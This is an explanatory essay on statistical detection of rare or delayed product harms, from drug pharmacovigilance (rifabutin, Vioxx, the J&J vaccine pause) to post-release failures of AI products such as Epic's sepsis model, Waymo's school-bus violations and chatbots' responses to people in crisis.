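A safe harbour lowers the risk of reporting a failure without raising the risk of staying silent. A pilot who strays off course knows that a controller may have seen it on radar, so reporting the mistake is the safer choice. An AI company may be the only one with records of what its model did. Its lawyers could reasonably advise it to say nothing unless the law penalises silence and gives someone outside the company a way to discover the failure.

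## Whether a rare or delayed harm can be told from chance

A count of reported harms means little by itself. The US National Academies give the example of a regulator that has received 30 reports of strokes in people taking a new drug. Some of those people would have had strokes anyway, and how many depends on how common strokes are and how many people take the drug. A regulator that relies on spontaneous reports rarely knows how many people take the drug, so it compares the reports on that drug with the reports on all the others.

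### Comparing reports with other reports

In 1968, Canada's reporting system acquired a cabinet with a separate pigeonhole for each combination of drug and adverse event, according to a history of the subject by CIOMS (2010), an international council of medical science organisations. Staff put coloured tabs on reports of severe or unusual events so that clusters would stand out. Computers now do the same job through disproportionality analysis, which checks whether an event makes up an unusually large share of the reports on one drug.

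The analysis starts by sorting every report in the database into one of four boxes:

| | Reports of the event | Reports of other events |
|---|---|---|
| The drug | a | b |
| All other drugs | c | d |

The proportional reporting ratio, or PRR, is the event's share of the drug's reports divided by its share of all other drugs' reports:

PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)]

If the drug has no connection with the event, the two shares should be about equal and the PRR should be close to 1.

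A standard example is rifabutin, an antibiotic that protects people with HIV against certain bacterial infections. Doctors suspected it of causing uveitis, a painful inflammation inside the eye. Grieve, in *Applied Bayesian Approaches in Safety and Pharmacovigilance*, gives the counts:

| | Uveitis | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| Rifabutin | 41 | 14 |
| All other drugs | 754 | 591,958 |

Uveitis accounts for 41 of rifabutin's 55 reports, or about 75%. For the other drugs it accounts for 754 of 592,712, or about 0.13%. So

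PRR = (41/55) / (754/592,712) ≈ 586

If rifabutin and uveitis were unrelated, the database should contain about 0.07 reports of them together (55 × 795/592,767). It contains 41, an excess that is obvious without a statistical test. *Drug-induced uveitis*, a review of the medical evidence, rates the link as definite.

Most combinations are less obvious, so analysts need a cut-off. *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) proposed requiring at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared, which is 22,740 for rifabutin, measures how far the counts in the table are from those expected by chance. A single table's value would exceed 4 by chance slightly less than one time in 20.

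Evans and colleagues tried the criteria on the 15 newly marketed drugs with the most British reports, using data from 1996 to 1998. They found 481 combinations that qualified. Of these, 70% were already known side effects, and 13% probably came from the disease the drug was treating. The remaining 17%, about 82 combinations, needed further investigation. That is between five and six per drug, which a regulator could manage.

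The known side effects show that the method can pick out real harms, but not that it would have found them before doctors did. CIOMS makes the same point about other tests of this kind. To be worth using, a statistical screen has to find harms earlier, or with less work, than people reading the reports would.

### Shrinking the small numbers

A database with 15,000 drug names and 16,000 terms for adverse events has 240 million possible two-by-two tables, by CIOMS's count. Most of these contain few or no reports, and small numbers produce extreme ratios. Grieve compares one report where 0.01 was expected with 100 reports where one was expected. Both are 100 times the expected number, but the first could easily be a coincidence or a mistake on one doctor's form.

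Bayesian methods deal with this by starting from the assumption that most drugs and events are unrelated, and moving away from it only as reports accumulate. The effect is to pull ratios from small counts towards 1, which statisticians call shrinkage. A simple version adds half a report to both the observed and the expected count:

One report, 0.01 expected: (1 + 0.5) / (0.01 + 0.5) ≈ 3

100 reports, one expected: (100 + 0.5) / (1 + 0.5) = 67

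The two ratios were identical before shrinkage, but afterward the better-supported one is more than 20 times larger. Rifabutin's 41 reports would still give a ratio of about 72.

CIOMS illustrates this with reports on the painkiller suprofen in the WHO's database. The first report of back pain arrived in late 1983, when there were only 46 reports on the drug. The ratio rose, but with so little data its range of uncertainty still included no association. After the third report, in late 1985, the whole range was above that level. Three reports were enough because the database held few reports on suprofen, so the expected number with back pain was very low.

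Shrinkage also lowers the scores of real associations when there are few reports of them. CIOMS says simpler methods may flag the same combination earlier, and that the results tend to converge once there are five or more reports. Because only a small share of harms is reported, five reports may mean that many more patients were harmed. There is no agreed way to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to find a real harm six months sooner.

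Britain's drug regulator, the MHRA, has replaced the PRR with a Bayesian measure, according to its *Overview of Signal Detection and Disproportionality*. For established medicines, it looks for serious events with at least three reports, a shrunken ratio of 2.5 and a lower limit of 1.8. Statistical filtering removes about 85% of drug-event pairs, but staff still examine reactions in fatal reports and in reports about children, whatever the ratio. For newer medicines under additional monitoring, they use the ratio only as a reference. This seems sensible, because a new drug has few reports and one well-described death can be more informative than a ratio.

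### What a ratio of reports leaves out

The PRR is calculated without the number of people who took the drug, so it does not measure risk and can change when the risk stays the same. Suppose 5 of a drug's 100 reports concern liver failure, compared with 1% for other drugs, so the PRR is 5. A newspaper story then prompts 900 people to report headaches. Liver failure now accounts for 5 of 1,000 reports, and the PRR drops to 0.5, which makes the drug look safer than average even though it causes as much liver failure as before.

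Reports on one drug can also hide a harm from another, which analysts call masking. Suppose 15 of a drug's 1,000 reports concern heart attacks, compared with 1,000 of the 100,000 reports on all other drugs. The PRR is only 1.5. But if 800 of those 1,000 heart attack reports concern one notorious drug with 5,000 reports in total, the remaining drugs have 200 heart attack reports out of 95,000. Leaving out the notorious drug raises the PRR to about 7.

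Harm from the illness being treated can also be mistaken for harm from the drug. People who take diabetes drugs have more heart attacks than people who take hay fever tablets, regardless of the drugs' effects. Analysts can compare drugs for the same disease, but they often lack the details needed to adjust for age, other illnesses or other medicines. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026) concludes that spontaneous reporting data can reveal associations but cannot establish that a drug caused a harm.

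Tan and colleagues also describe newer methods that estimate how strong an association is and how uncertain that estimate is, instead of only flagging it or not. Two drugs might both have an estimated ratio of 1.5, but an investigator should treat one with a plausible range of 1.05 to 4.95 differently from one with a range of 1.45 to 1.65. Better statistics still cannot recover unreported cases, and a low ratio does not show that a drug is safe.

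### Six cases of an unusual clot

On 13 April 2021, US health authorities recommended pausing use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine, which they had authorised 45 days earlier. They had six reports of a rare clot in the veins that drain the brain, among more than 6.8 million doses. The six patients were women aged 18 to 48, and all had low levels of platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot.

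Six cases would have been much less convincing without the low platelets. Suppose ten in every million people have a clot of this kind each year for other reasons. In the two weeks after 6.8 million vaccinations, there would then be about 2.6 cases by coincidence:

6.8 million × 10/1 million × 2/52 ≈ 2.6

If the cases are independent, six or more would occur by chance about one time in 20. If only one in ten of these ordinary clots comes with low platelets, the expected number falls to 0.26 and the chance of six or more to about 1 in 3 million. These rates are illustrative, but they show how an unusual combination of symptoms can turn a weak signal into a strong one.

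Doctors were also ready to recognise it. Since March, European regulators had been investigating the same combination in people who had received AstraZeneca's vaccine, which uses similar technology. The American authorities also knew roughly how many doses people had received, which they rarely know for a drug.

The pause lasted ten days. By its end, investigators had identified 15 cases, and the vaccine returned to use with a warning. During the pause, the authorities also told doctors that heparin, a standard treatment for clots, could be dangerous for these patients.

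Statistical screening had a supporting role. An FDA email released by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee describes an analysis of reports up to 23 April, the day the pause ended. The analyst had grouped several diagnostic terms related to a clotting disorder with low platelets so the software could display them together. A new syndrome often has no code of its own, and its cases may be scattered among several older diagnoses until someone realises they belong together.

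### Vioxx

Heart attacks are so common that a doctor has little reason to blame a drug for one. This is largely why the harm from rofecoxib, which the American company Merck sold as Vioxx, took so long to establish.

Merck launched Vioxx in May 1999 as a painkiller that was easier on the stomach than older drugs such as naproxen, which can cause bleeding ulcers. Annual sales reached $2 billion, according to HCPLive. More than 80 million people took it before Merck withdrew it on 30 September 2004.

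#### VIGOR and the naproxen theory

VIGOR, a trial of 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis, compared a high dose of Vioxx with naproxen for a median of nine months. The Vioxx group had about half as many serious stomach problems, as Merck had hoped to show. But 20 people in the Vioxx group (about 0.5%) had heart attacks, compared with 4 (about 0.1%) in the naproxen group.

Merck submitted the VIGOR results to the FDA in June 2000. Because nobody in the trial took a placebo, the difference could mean that Vioxx caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. Merck favoured the second explanation. To explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent about four in five heart attacks, while aspirin, a well-studied drug that does protect the heart, prevents about a third. Naproxen might have explained part of the difference, but it was a poor explanation for all of it.

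A warning about heart attacks and strokes reached the American label in April 2002, 22 months after the submission. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2018) describes the original reading of VIGOR as a misinterpretation. The trial had found the harm, so better detection alone would not have solved the problem.

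#### What Merck disclosed

The VIGOR paper reported 17 heart attacks in the Vioxx group and left out three others. In December 2005, the *New England Journal of Medicine* issued an expression of concern, saying that at least two of the authors had known about the three cases more than four months before publication. The authors replied that the cases came after a cut-off date set in advance. Merck had given the FDA the full count, so the omission misled the journal's readers more than the regulator.

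HCPLive also reports that concerns about the heart existed while Merck was still developing Vioxx. In November 2004, Merck's chief executive told a Senate committee that, until the last trial, the combined results of the company's randomised trials had shown no added risk compared with placebo. But Joseph Ross and colleagues later pooled Merck's placebo-controlled trials and calculated that, by June 2001, patients on Vioxx already had about 35% more heart attacks, strokes, other clots or deaths than patients on placebo. The difference was only borderline statistically significant at that point, more than three years before the withdrawal.

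Merck agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle thousands of lawsuits, without admitting fault. Whether its scientists concealed the danger or convinced themselves it wasn't real, Merck had more data than anyone else and the most to lose if that data was interpreted as showing harm.

#### APPROVe and the withdrawal

APPROVe tested whether Vioxx could stop colon polyps from returning. The 2,586 participants took either 25 mg of Vioxx a day or a placebo, so naproxen could not explain any difference between the groups. There were 46 heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events in the Vioxx group and 26 in the placebo group, or 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patients a year. The trial stopped early, and Merck withdrew the drug.

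Merck said the risk appeared only after 18 months of use. The journal corrected this claim in 2006 because the analysis did not support it.

The APPROVe rates help explain why ordinary doctors noticed so little. A doctor with 50 patients like these on Vioxx would expect 0.75 events a year, compared with 0.39 if none of them took it. The difference is roughly one extra event every three years, among patients old enough that a heart attack would not be surprising.

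#### How many people it harmed

David Graham, a drug-safety scientist at the FDA, and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2005 that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. They applied the increase in risk found in the VIGOR and APPROVe trials to the usual rate of heart disease and how much Vioxx Americans had used.

The calculation is reasonable, but each of its inputs is uncertain. VIGOR may have overstated the risk if naproxen protected the heart even slightly. The people in the trials also differed from ordinary patients, and a small error in the usual rate of heart disease changes the total by thousands. Senior FDA officials distanced the agency from Graham's conclusions when he presented an earlier version of the estimate to the Senate. Because nobody can identify which heart attacks the drug caused, the estimate is best read as an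 indication that there were tens of thousands of cases.

A much larger worldwide estimate has weaker support. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) mentions a potential 1.3 million extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events. This figure comes from multiplying 80 million users by the 16 extra events per 1,000 patients in APPROVe. But people in APPROVe were meant to take Vioxx for three years, while many ordinary users took it for a few weeks.

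### New powers after Vioxx

Before 2007, the FDA had limited power over drugs it had already approved. It could ask for a Phase IV study, and the company would often promise one, but the agency had few ways to enforce the promise. A law passed that year lets the FDA order studies of known serious risks, signals of serious risk, and unexpected risks that the available data suggest, but only after it decides that spontaneous reports and its own searches of health records would not be enough. The FDA can fine companies that fail to comply.

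An FDA order for a study does not guarantee a quick answer. Steven Woloshin and colleagues examined 614 studies that the FDA had required or companies had agreed to in 2009 and 2010. Five to six years later, just over half were complete and about a fifth had not started. These figures cover studies of effectiveness as well as safety, come from the early years of the FDA's new powers, and do not show how many studies met their original deadlines. But recruitment remains a problem, because patients have little reason to join a trial of a treatment their doctor can already prescribe.

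The same law required the FDA to build a system for searching health records, which became Sentinel. Insurers and health systems keep their own data, run the FDA's programs on them and send back summaries, so the agency does not need to collect the records in one place. By 2016, the system covered 178 million people, according to Patadia and colleagues.

Sentinel solves two of the problems with spontaneous reports. It counts patients who took the drug and had no trouble, so it shows how many people were exposed. It also includes events such as heart attacks that nobody suspected a drug of causing, because hospitals record them anyway.

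The FDA first used Sentinel to check for harms it already suspected. Duke University (2020) reported that the agency intended to improve its ability to find new ones. Finding new harms is harder because an analyst must search thousands of diagnoses, and some will appear linked to a drug by chance.

Health records have not replaced reports of suspected harms. In 2026, Tan and colleagues still describe report databases as a major source of evidence on drug harms, and Moslemzadeh and colleagues say drug monitoring relies mainly on them. The FDA's new Adverse Event Monitoring System still lacks data on how many people were exposed to each product. Europe had no permanent system like Sentinel when Patadia and colleagues wrote in 2018, but its medicines regulator has since built DARWIN EU, a network for studies using health records.

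### Looking every month without crying wolf

A monitoring system ought to check new data often, but frequent checks make false alarms more likely. If an analyst applies a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm ten times as data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 19%. If the checks continue indefinitely, a false alarm is eventually certain, even when the product does no harm.

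Sequential testing fixes this by setting a stricter limit at the start, so that the total chance of a false alarm stays at 5% across all the planned looks. One widely used version compares the observed number of cases, O, with the number expected if the drug were harmless, E. Whenever O is larger than E, the analyst calculates

score = O × ln(O/E) − (O − E)

and raises an alarm if the score passes the limit. The limit depends on how long the monitoring will run. Take 3.5 as an example. If the drug doubles the risk, O is about 2E, and the score is E × (2 ln 2 − 1), or 0.386E. It reaches 3.5 when E is about 9, by which time 18 patients have had the event.

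The same sum for other increases in risk gives:

| Effect of the drug on risk | Cases expected without it | Cases observed at the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times higher | 0.25 | about 3 |
| Doubled | 9 | 18 |
| 50% higher | 32 | 49 |
| 20% higher | 186 | 224 |

These are typical values, and some alarms will come earlier or later by chance. They explain most of the contrast between the vaccine and Vioxx. A few cases are enough to detect a harm that rarely happens for other reasons, but detecting a small increase in a common harm takes hundreds.

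Rarity alone doesn't make a harm easy to find. If a disease strikes one person in a million each year and a drug doubles the risk, reaching nine expected cases would take nine million patient-years of use. If heart attacks strike 1% of patients a year and a drug doubles that risk, the same number takes only 900 patient-years. The harms found quickly are both rare and almost unknown without the product, such as uveitis with rifabutin or limb defects with thalidomide.

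More data also cannot remove bias. Suppose people who take a new painkiller already have 20% more heart attacks because they are older and sicker. With enough patients, a sequential test will flag the drug with high statistical confidence even if it is harmless. The result is meaningful only if the analyst has chosen a fair comparison.

### How soon health records would have caught Vioxx

*Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks* (2007) tried sequential testing on old claims data from nine American health plans. It used five drug-harm pairs known to be linked and two that should not have raised an alarm. The drugs included Vioxx. The test found four of the five known harms, between 13 and 39 months after monitoring began, and raised no false alarms on the other two pairs. Two pairs are too few to establish how often false alarms would happen in practice.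 Searching records can also take years to reveal a harm, although a larger network would gather the same number of cases sooner.

Two later studies reconstructed the Vioxx case. Patadia and colleagues used health records from Denmark, Italy, the Netherlands and Britain, covering about 30 million people. The records showed a strong association with heart attacks by the third quarter of 2000, when patients taking Vioxx had them at about 4.5 times the rate of those not taking it. In the WHO's database of spontaneous reports, the same harm did not cross the detection threshold until the last quarter of 2004, just after the drug was withdrawn.

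By the end of 2010, the database held 2,422 reports, and 93% of them concerned heart attacks that happened before Vioxx was withdrawn but were reported only afterwards. Publicity and lawsuits probably prompted many of these reports. The association between Vioxx and heart attacks looked overwhelming in the database by 2006, too late to help anyone taking the drug.

The four-year advantage of health records is probably overstated. The method did not correct for differences between Vioxx users and other patients, and the ratio of 4.5 fell to around 2 as data accumulated, which suggests that the early figure was partly due to bias or chance. Patadia and colleagues add that data would have reached investigators six months to a year late. Their search of the reports may also have missed earlier ones filed under "myocardial infarction", because the terms they list include only "acute myocardial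 infarction" and not the broader name.

Moslemzadeh and colleagues used British general practice records and designed their comparisons more carefully. They first matched 3,218 Vioxx users who had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with 10,745 users who had not. Over the whole period, people currently taking the drug had an 18% higher risk than those who had stopped more than six months earlier. This comparison would have revealed the harm after three years on the market, when the estimated increase was 46%. The estimate at two years was 48%, but it was based on fewer cases and could still have been due to chance.

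They then compared each patient with themselves. If Vioxx triggers heart attacks, patients should be more likely to have been taking it in the three months before the attack than in earlier three-month periods. This design allows for anything about a patient that stays the same, such as sex or a family history of heart disease. It detected the harm after two years, in about May 2001, more than three years before the withdrawal.

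Use of Vioxx was growing, so a patient was more likely to be taking it in any later period than in an earlier one, even if the drug had no effect on the heart. This could explain part of the gap between the 83% increase in risk that the design found over the whole period and the 18% from the matched comparison. In both studies, the researchers also had a large advantage over a regulator in 2001, because they already knew which drug and which harm to look for.

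Together, the studies make it likely that a good system would have raised the alarm in 2001 or 2002. It is less clear that anyone would have withdrawn the drug then. Regulators already had the VIGOR results, and a disputed association in health records might have led to another argument about naproxen. But the records could have made it harder to argue that naproxen explained the VIGOR results, since researchers could have compared Vioxx with several other painkillers, or with no painkiller.

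### Harms that take years to appear

A delayed harm weakens all of these methods. Reports are likely to be even scarcer than usual. Comparing patients with themselves works best when the harm follows soon after use, and insurance records may end when a patient changes jobs. With DES, sequential testing would have had no cases to count until the daughters grew up, and would then have required their mothers' prescription records.

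A distinctive harm is easier to trace even after a long delay, which is why eight patients were enough to link DES to a rare cancer. The hardest harm to detect is a small, late increase in something that many people suffer anyway. If DES had instead made breast cancer 20% more common at the age of 60, doctors might never have connected the two.

AI could cause each kind of harm. If an AI agent broke into companies' computer systems, investigators could examine each break-in individually, much as they could with the unusual clots. A chatbot that made its users 20% more likely to become depressed would be closer to Vioxx. The provider's logs would show how much each person had used it, but not reliably who later became depressed. Someone would have to link the logs to health records and find a fair comparison group, which gets harder as more people start using chatbots.

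## What the data show about AI in hospitals, cars and chatbots

AI products have already failed in serious ways after release, but official reporting systems seldom revealed the failures. Researchers found the clearest hospital case by comparing a model's predictions with the outcomes of thousands of patients. Driverless cars are the easiest to judge, because their operators know how far the cars have driven, and chatbots are the hardest.

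### Adverse event reports on medical AI

In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Babic, Cohen and colleagues searched MAUDE, the FDA's device database, for reports on AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023. They linked 823 devices to 943 reports, an average of just over one each.

Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports, or 63%. The paper says that fewer than five devices produced more than 98% of the reports, but the four largest product categories in its own table contain only 82%. On either figure, most of the devices had few reports or none. They may be safe, or hospitals may rarely use them, or nobody may report their failures. The two products with the most reports may have the manufacturers that are most diligent about reporting. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without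 knowing how often people use each device.

None of the reports gave the location of the event, and about a third gave no date. Manufacturers classified 91% as malfunctions and two as deaths. The details in both death reports suggest that the device was not involved. In another case, a heart-scan analysis wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent care. The manufacturer reported an injury, then found that a human analyst had made the mistake.

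Even complete forms would miss many AI failures, because each form describes one patient. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, and only 30 have it. No single result shows a malfunction, because a patient with an 80% chance of having the disease may not have it. But if the model were accurate, about 80 of the patients would have the disease, give or take four, so 30 is far too low to be explained by chance. Someone would have to look at all 100 results together to notice the error.

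The forms also have no place to report that a model has become less accurate as its patients changed, or that it works worse for one ethnic group than for another. Doctors who ignore a tool because they find it useless probably won't report that either. Disproportionality analysis compares reports, so it cannot find these failures, which go unreported. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers tell the FDA every three months about important changes in a model's training data or in how hospitals use the model. That would show the agency where to look, but someone would still have to check the model's predictions against patients' diagnoses.

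### Which AI devices get recalled

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examines whether devices with less clinical evidence are more likely to be recalled. It covers 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), half of those within 458 days of authorisation. More recalls will probably follow, since some devices were still new when the study ended.

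Manufacturers recalled 2.6% of the devices that had a clinical performance study, 7.8% of those that did not, and 7.2% of those whose public documents did not say. Recall rates also varied with other features of the devices. The rate was 12.1% for devices that combine software with hardware and 2.1% for software alone. After adjusting for such features, Ren and colleagues estimated that missing information about clinical studies raised the risk of recall by 39%, with a plausible range from a 16% lower risk to one three and a half times as high. They present this as an increased risk, but the data are also compatible with no effect.

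For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, Ren and colleagues found no adverse event report in MAUDE and no safety notice on the websites of 18 European regulators. Anyone who watched only those sources would have had no warning of about half the recalls. The researchers may have missed some reports or notices, because they searched by device and manufacturer name.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays in their own hospital. It missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%, while raising an alert for 18% of all stays. It caught only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated in time.

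One measure of such a model is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but the Michigan team found 63%. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic relied on billing records to decide who had sepsis and dated its onset from when a doctor intervened. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and ignored alerts that came after a doctor had acted.

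The score depends heavily on when the predictions are made. In a later study of 77,000 patients, described in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the same model scored 87% when researchers counted predictions from every stage of a patient's stay, including many that came too late to help. Michigan was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* combined three outside studies and found a score of 65%.

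Doctors had used the model for about three years before the Michigan results appeared. A single case of sepsis missed by the model doesn't stand out, because doctors miss sepsis too. The Michigan team could find the pattern of missed cases only because it had both the model's scores and the patients' records in the same place and chose to compare them.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version scored between 82% and 92% and beat the original at every site, but false alarms remain a problem. At an alert level that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Staff would have had to deal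 with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case in the next 12 hours.

The correction has also spread slowly. According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

Monitoring a model like this is also difficult because treating patients in response to its correct warnings can make those warnings look like false alarms. Suppose a model flags 100 patients as about to deteriorate, and 50 of them would do so without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 40 of them from deteriorating. The records then show that only 10 got worse, so the warnings appear to have been right 10% of the time instead of 50%. A hospital might stop using the model for that reason.

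A hospital could avoid the problem by withholding alerts from some patients at random, but that might deny them care they need. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) proposes estimating how many patients would have deteriorated without the alerts. This method recovered the model's true accuracy in simulations, but it depends on knowing how well the treatment works, which is often uncertain.

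### Crashes per mile

A 2021 order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car-safety regulator, requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. But it doesn't require them to report mileage, so the reports alone can't be used to calculate the number of crashes per mile.

California requires companies that test driverless cars on its public roads to report each collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks the press-based AI Incident Database against these records. Between 2019 and early 2025, the database never recorded more than four driverless-car incidents in a month, while the state received as many as 22 collision reports. The correlation between the two series was only 0.12, where 1 is a perfect match,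 and allowing for delays in press coverage did not raise it much. News coverage therefore gave almost no indication of when collisions were becoming more or less common.

Monthly incidents stayed roughly flat from late 2020 to late 2024, but companies drove more, so the rate per million miles appeared to fall. With so few incidents, a fall that large would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time even if the cars were no safer.

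Measuring the rarest harms takes enormous mileage. If human drivers cause one death for every 80 million miles, which is close to the American rate, then by the rule of three a driverless fleet would have to cover 240 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. Lesser injuries are more common than deaths, so they can be usefully compared sooner. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, says its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). This is the company's own figure, and it depends on comparing its cars with people who drive on similar roads.

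### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo made that claim while announcing a recall. Its cars had been driving past stopped school buses with flashing red lights, sometimes while children were getting on or off. Even complete crash statistics would not include this failure unless a car hit someone.

Footage from Atlanta showed a Waymo going around a stopped school bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall* reports that the Atlanta case led Austin's school district to review recordings from its own buses. By early December it had found 20 violations since the first week of term in August. The cameras were there to catch human drivers, so they recorded Waymo's violations whether or not anyone suspected the company.

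Waymo wrote to the Austin school district on 5 November that it had updated its software to stop its cars from illegally passing school buses. Five of the first 19 violations came after that letter, according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025). The company said it had finished installing a fix on all affected cars on 17 November, but a 20th violation followed on 1 December. Waymo still thought its latest changes were sufficient, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company refused to suspend service in school districts. On 10 December, Waymo notified NHTSA of a recall covering 3,067 vehicles.

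The violations continued after the fix. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports a total of 24 in Austin by mid-January, and the NTSB opened its own investigation that month. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall was adequate. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Reuters, 2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the fix.

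The Austin figures are too small to show whether the fix helped. The district recorded 20 violations in about 14 weeks of school, then four more in roughly the next four weeks. At the earlier rate, it would have recorded about six in those four weeks. Even if the fix had done nothing, four or fewer would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time.

NHTSA's finding does not settle the question either. The period after the fix was longer than the one before it, and Waymo was running more cars by the end, so most of the incidents could have happened after the fix even if each car had become safer. The right measure of exposure is the number of times a Waymo met a stopped school bus. Waymo could probably work that out from its cars' recordings, but it can't be worked out from total mileage.

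There is some sign of later improvement. Bot Mutiny (2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no citations since March. At the early rate in Austin's school district, that district alone would have recorded more than 20 in the school weeks since then, so a true zero would be very unlikely to be luck. But a violation leads to a citation only if a camera records it and the police follow up, and NHTSA has not reached a conclusion.

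Other faults have appeared in the meantime. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles on 30 November because some had entered closed motorway lanes or failed to stay stopped when police signalled.

### Chatbots and people in crisis

The public learned from news reports and lawsuits that chatbots might be harming vulnerable people. From 2024, journalists reported the suicides of people, many of them teenagers, who had confided in a chatbot, often over thousands of messages. Some of the families sued, alleging that the products lacked adequate safeguards.

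OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, 2026). ChatGPT had about 850 million weekly users by that December, so at the same rate about 1.3 million people a week would have had such conversations.

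OpenAI's figure of 0.15% shows that very many people in crisis talk to a chatbot, so its answers matter, but it doesn't show that the chatbot caused the crisis. About 5% of American adults say in surveys that they seriously considered suicide in the past year. If each episode lasted a week, roughly 0.1% of adults would be going through one at any time, so 0.15% is not obviously higher than it would be without chatbots. The figure isn't reassuring either, because nobody knows what share of people in crisis tell a chatbot about it, and OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change figures for such rare events.

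If chatbots cause suicides, the effect is probably like that of Vioxx, a small increase in something that already happens often. But chatbots have so many users that there would be enough cases to detect it. If 10 in every 100,000 users die by suicide each year for unrelated reasons, there would be about 230 such deaths a day among 850 million users. Detecting a 20% increase takes roughly 186 expected cases, so in principle a single day's deaths would be enough.

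OpenAI does not know which of its users have died, and a fair comparison group would be hard to find. People may turn to a chatbot because they are already lonely or depressed, so heavy users could have a higher suicide rate even if the chatbot helped them. The chatbot may also have saved some users' lives, which a proper estimate of the harm would have to subtract.

A provider could solve part of this problem when it replaces one model with another. If it gave the new model to a random half of its users first, the two groups would differ only in the model they used. The provider could then compare how often people in each group showed signs of crisis in later conversations. The comparison would miss anyone who stopped using the product, including those who died, and the experiment would be hard to defend if the provider already suspected that one model was more dangerous.

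### Separating exposure from harm

Mengesha and colleagues offer a way to use imperfect public data in the meantime. An analyst first asks a precise question about who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. They then estimate how exposure and harm have each changed between two periods, and divide the change in harm by the change in exposure to see whether harm per exposure has risen or fallen. The result falls into one of four categories:

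| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

If the data are too poor, the analyst declines to classify the harm.

They try this on American conversations in which someone seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and count those in which the chatbot encourages the person or fails to discourage them. A raw count from the AI Incident Database is inadequate because one or two entries can dominate it. Matching entries from 2024 described two such conversations. Those from 2025 described between about 10,000 and 110,000, almost entirely because two entries concerned large numbers of users or chatbots at once.

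For a better estimate, Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's 0.15% to the estimated number of Americans who used any chatbot each week. This gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They then used OpenAI's tests of successive models to estimate that 60% of responses were bad until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year. By this estimate, about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025 included a bad response.

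Harm therefore grew by a factor of about 1.7 while exposure grew by a factor of 3. Harm per exposure fell to a little over half its earlier level (1.7/3), which puts the case in the "mitigating" category. After allowing for uncertainty in the estimates, Mengesha and colleagues give that category a probability of 59% and "escalating" a probability of 10%. The remaining 32% is the probability that the trends are too weak to classify.

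The calculation shows that a product can become safer per use while the total harm rises, but its inputs are weak. OpenAI measured its models on especially difficult conversations, so the share of bad responses in ordinary conversations was probably lower. The estimate also assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT, including companion apps that are popular with teenagers and designed to agree with them.

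More seriously, the framework can be used to measure whether chatbots respond better to people in crisis, but not whether they cause crises. It applies the same 0.15% to both years, so it could not have shown whether chatbots made more people suicidal in 2025. Even with a separate figure for each year, the extra conversations would have counted as exposure, which might have made the product look safer.

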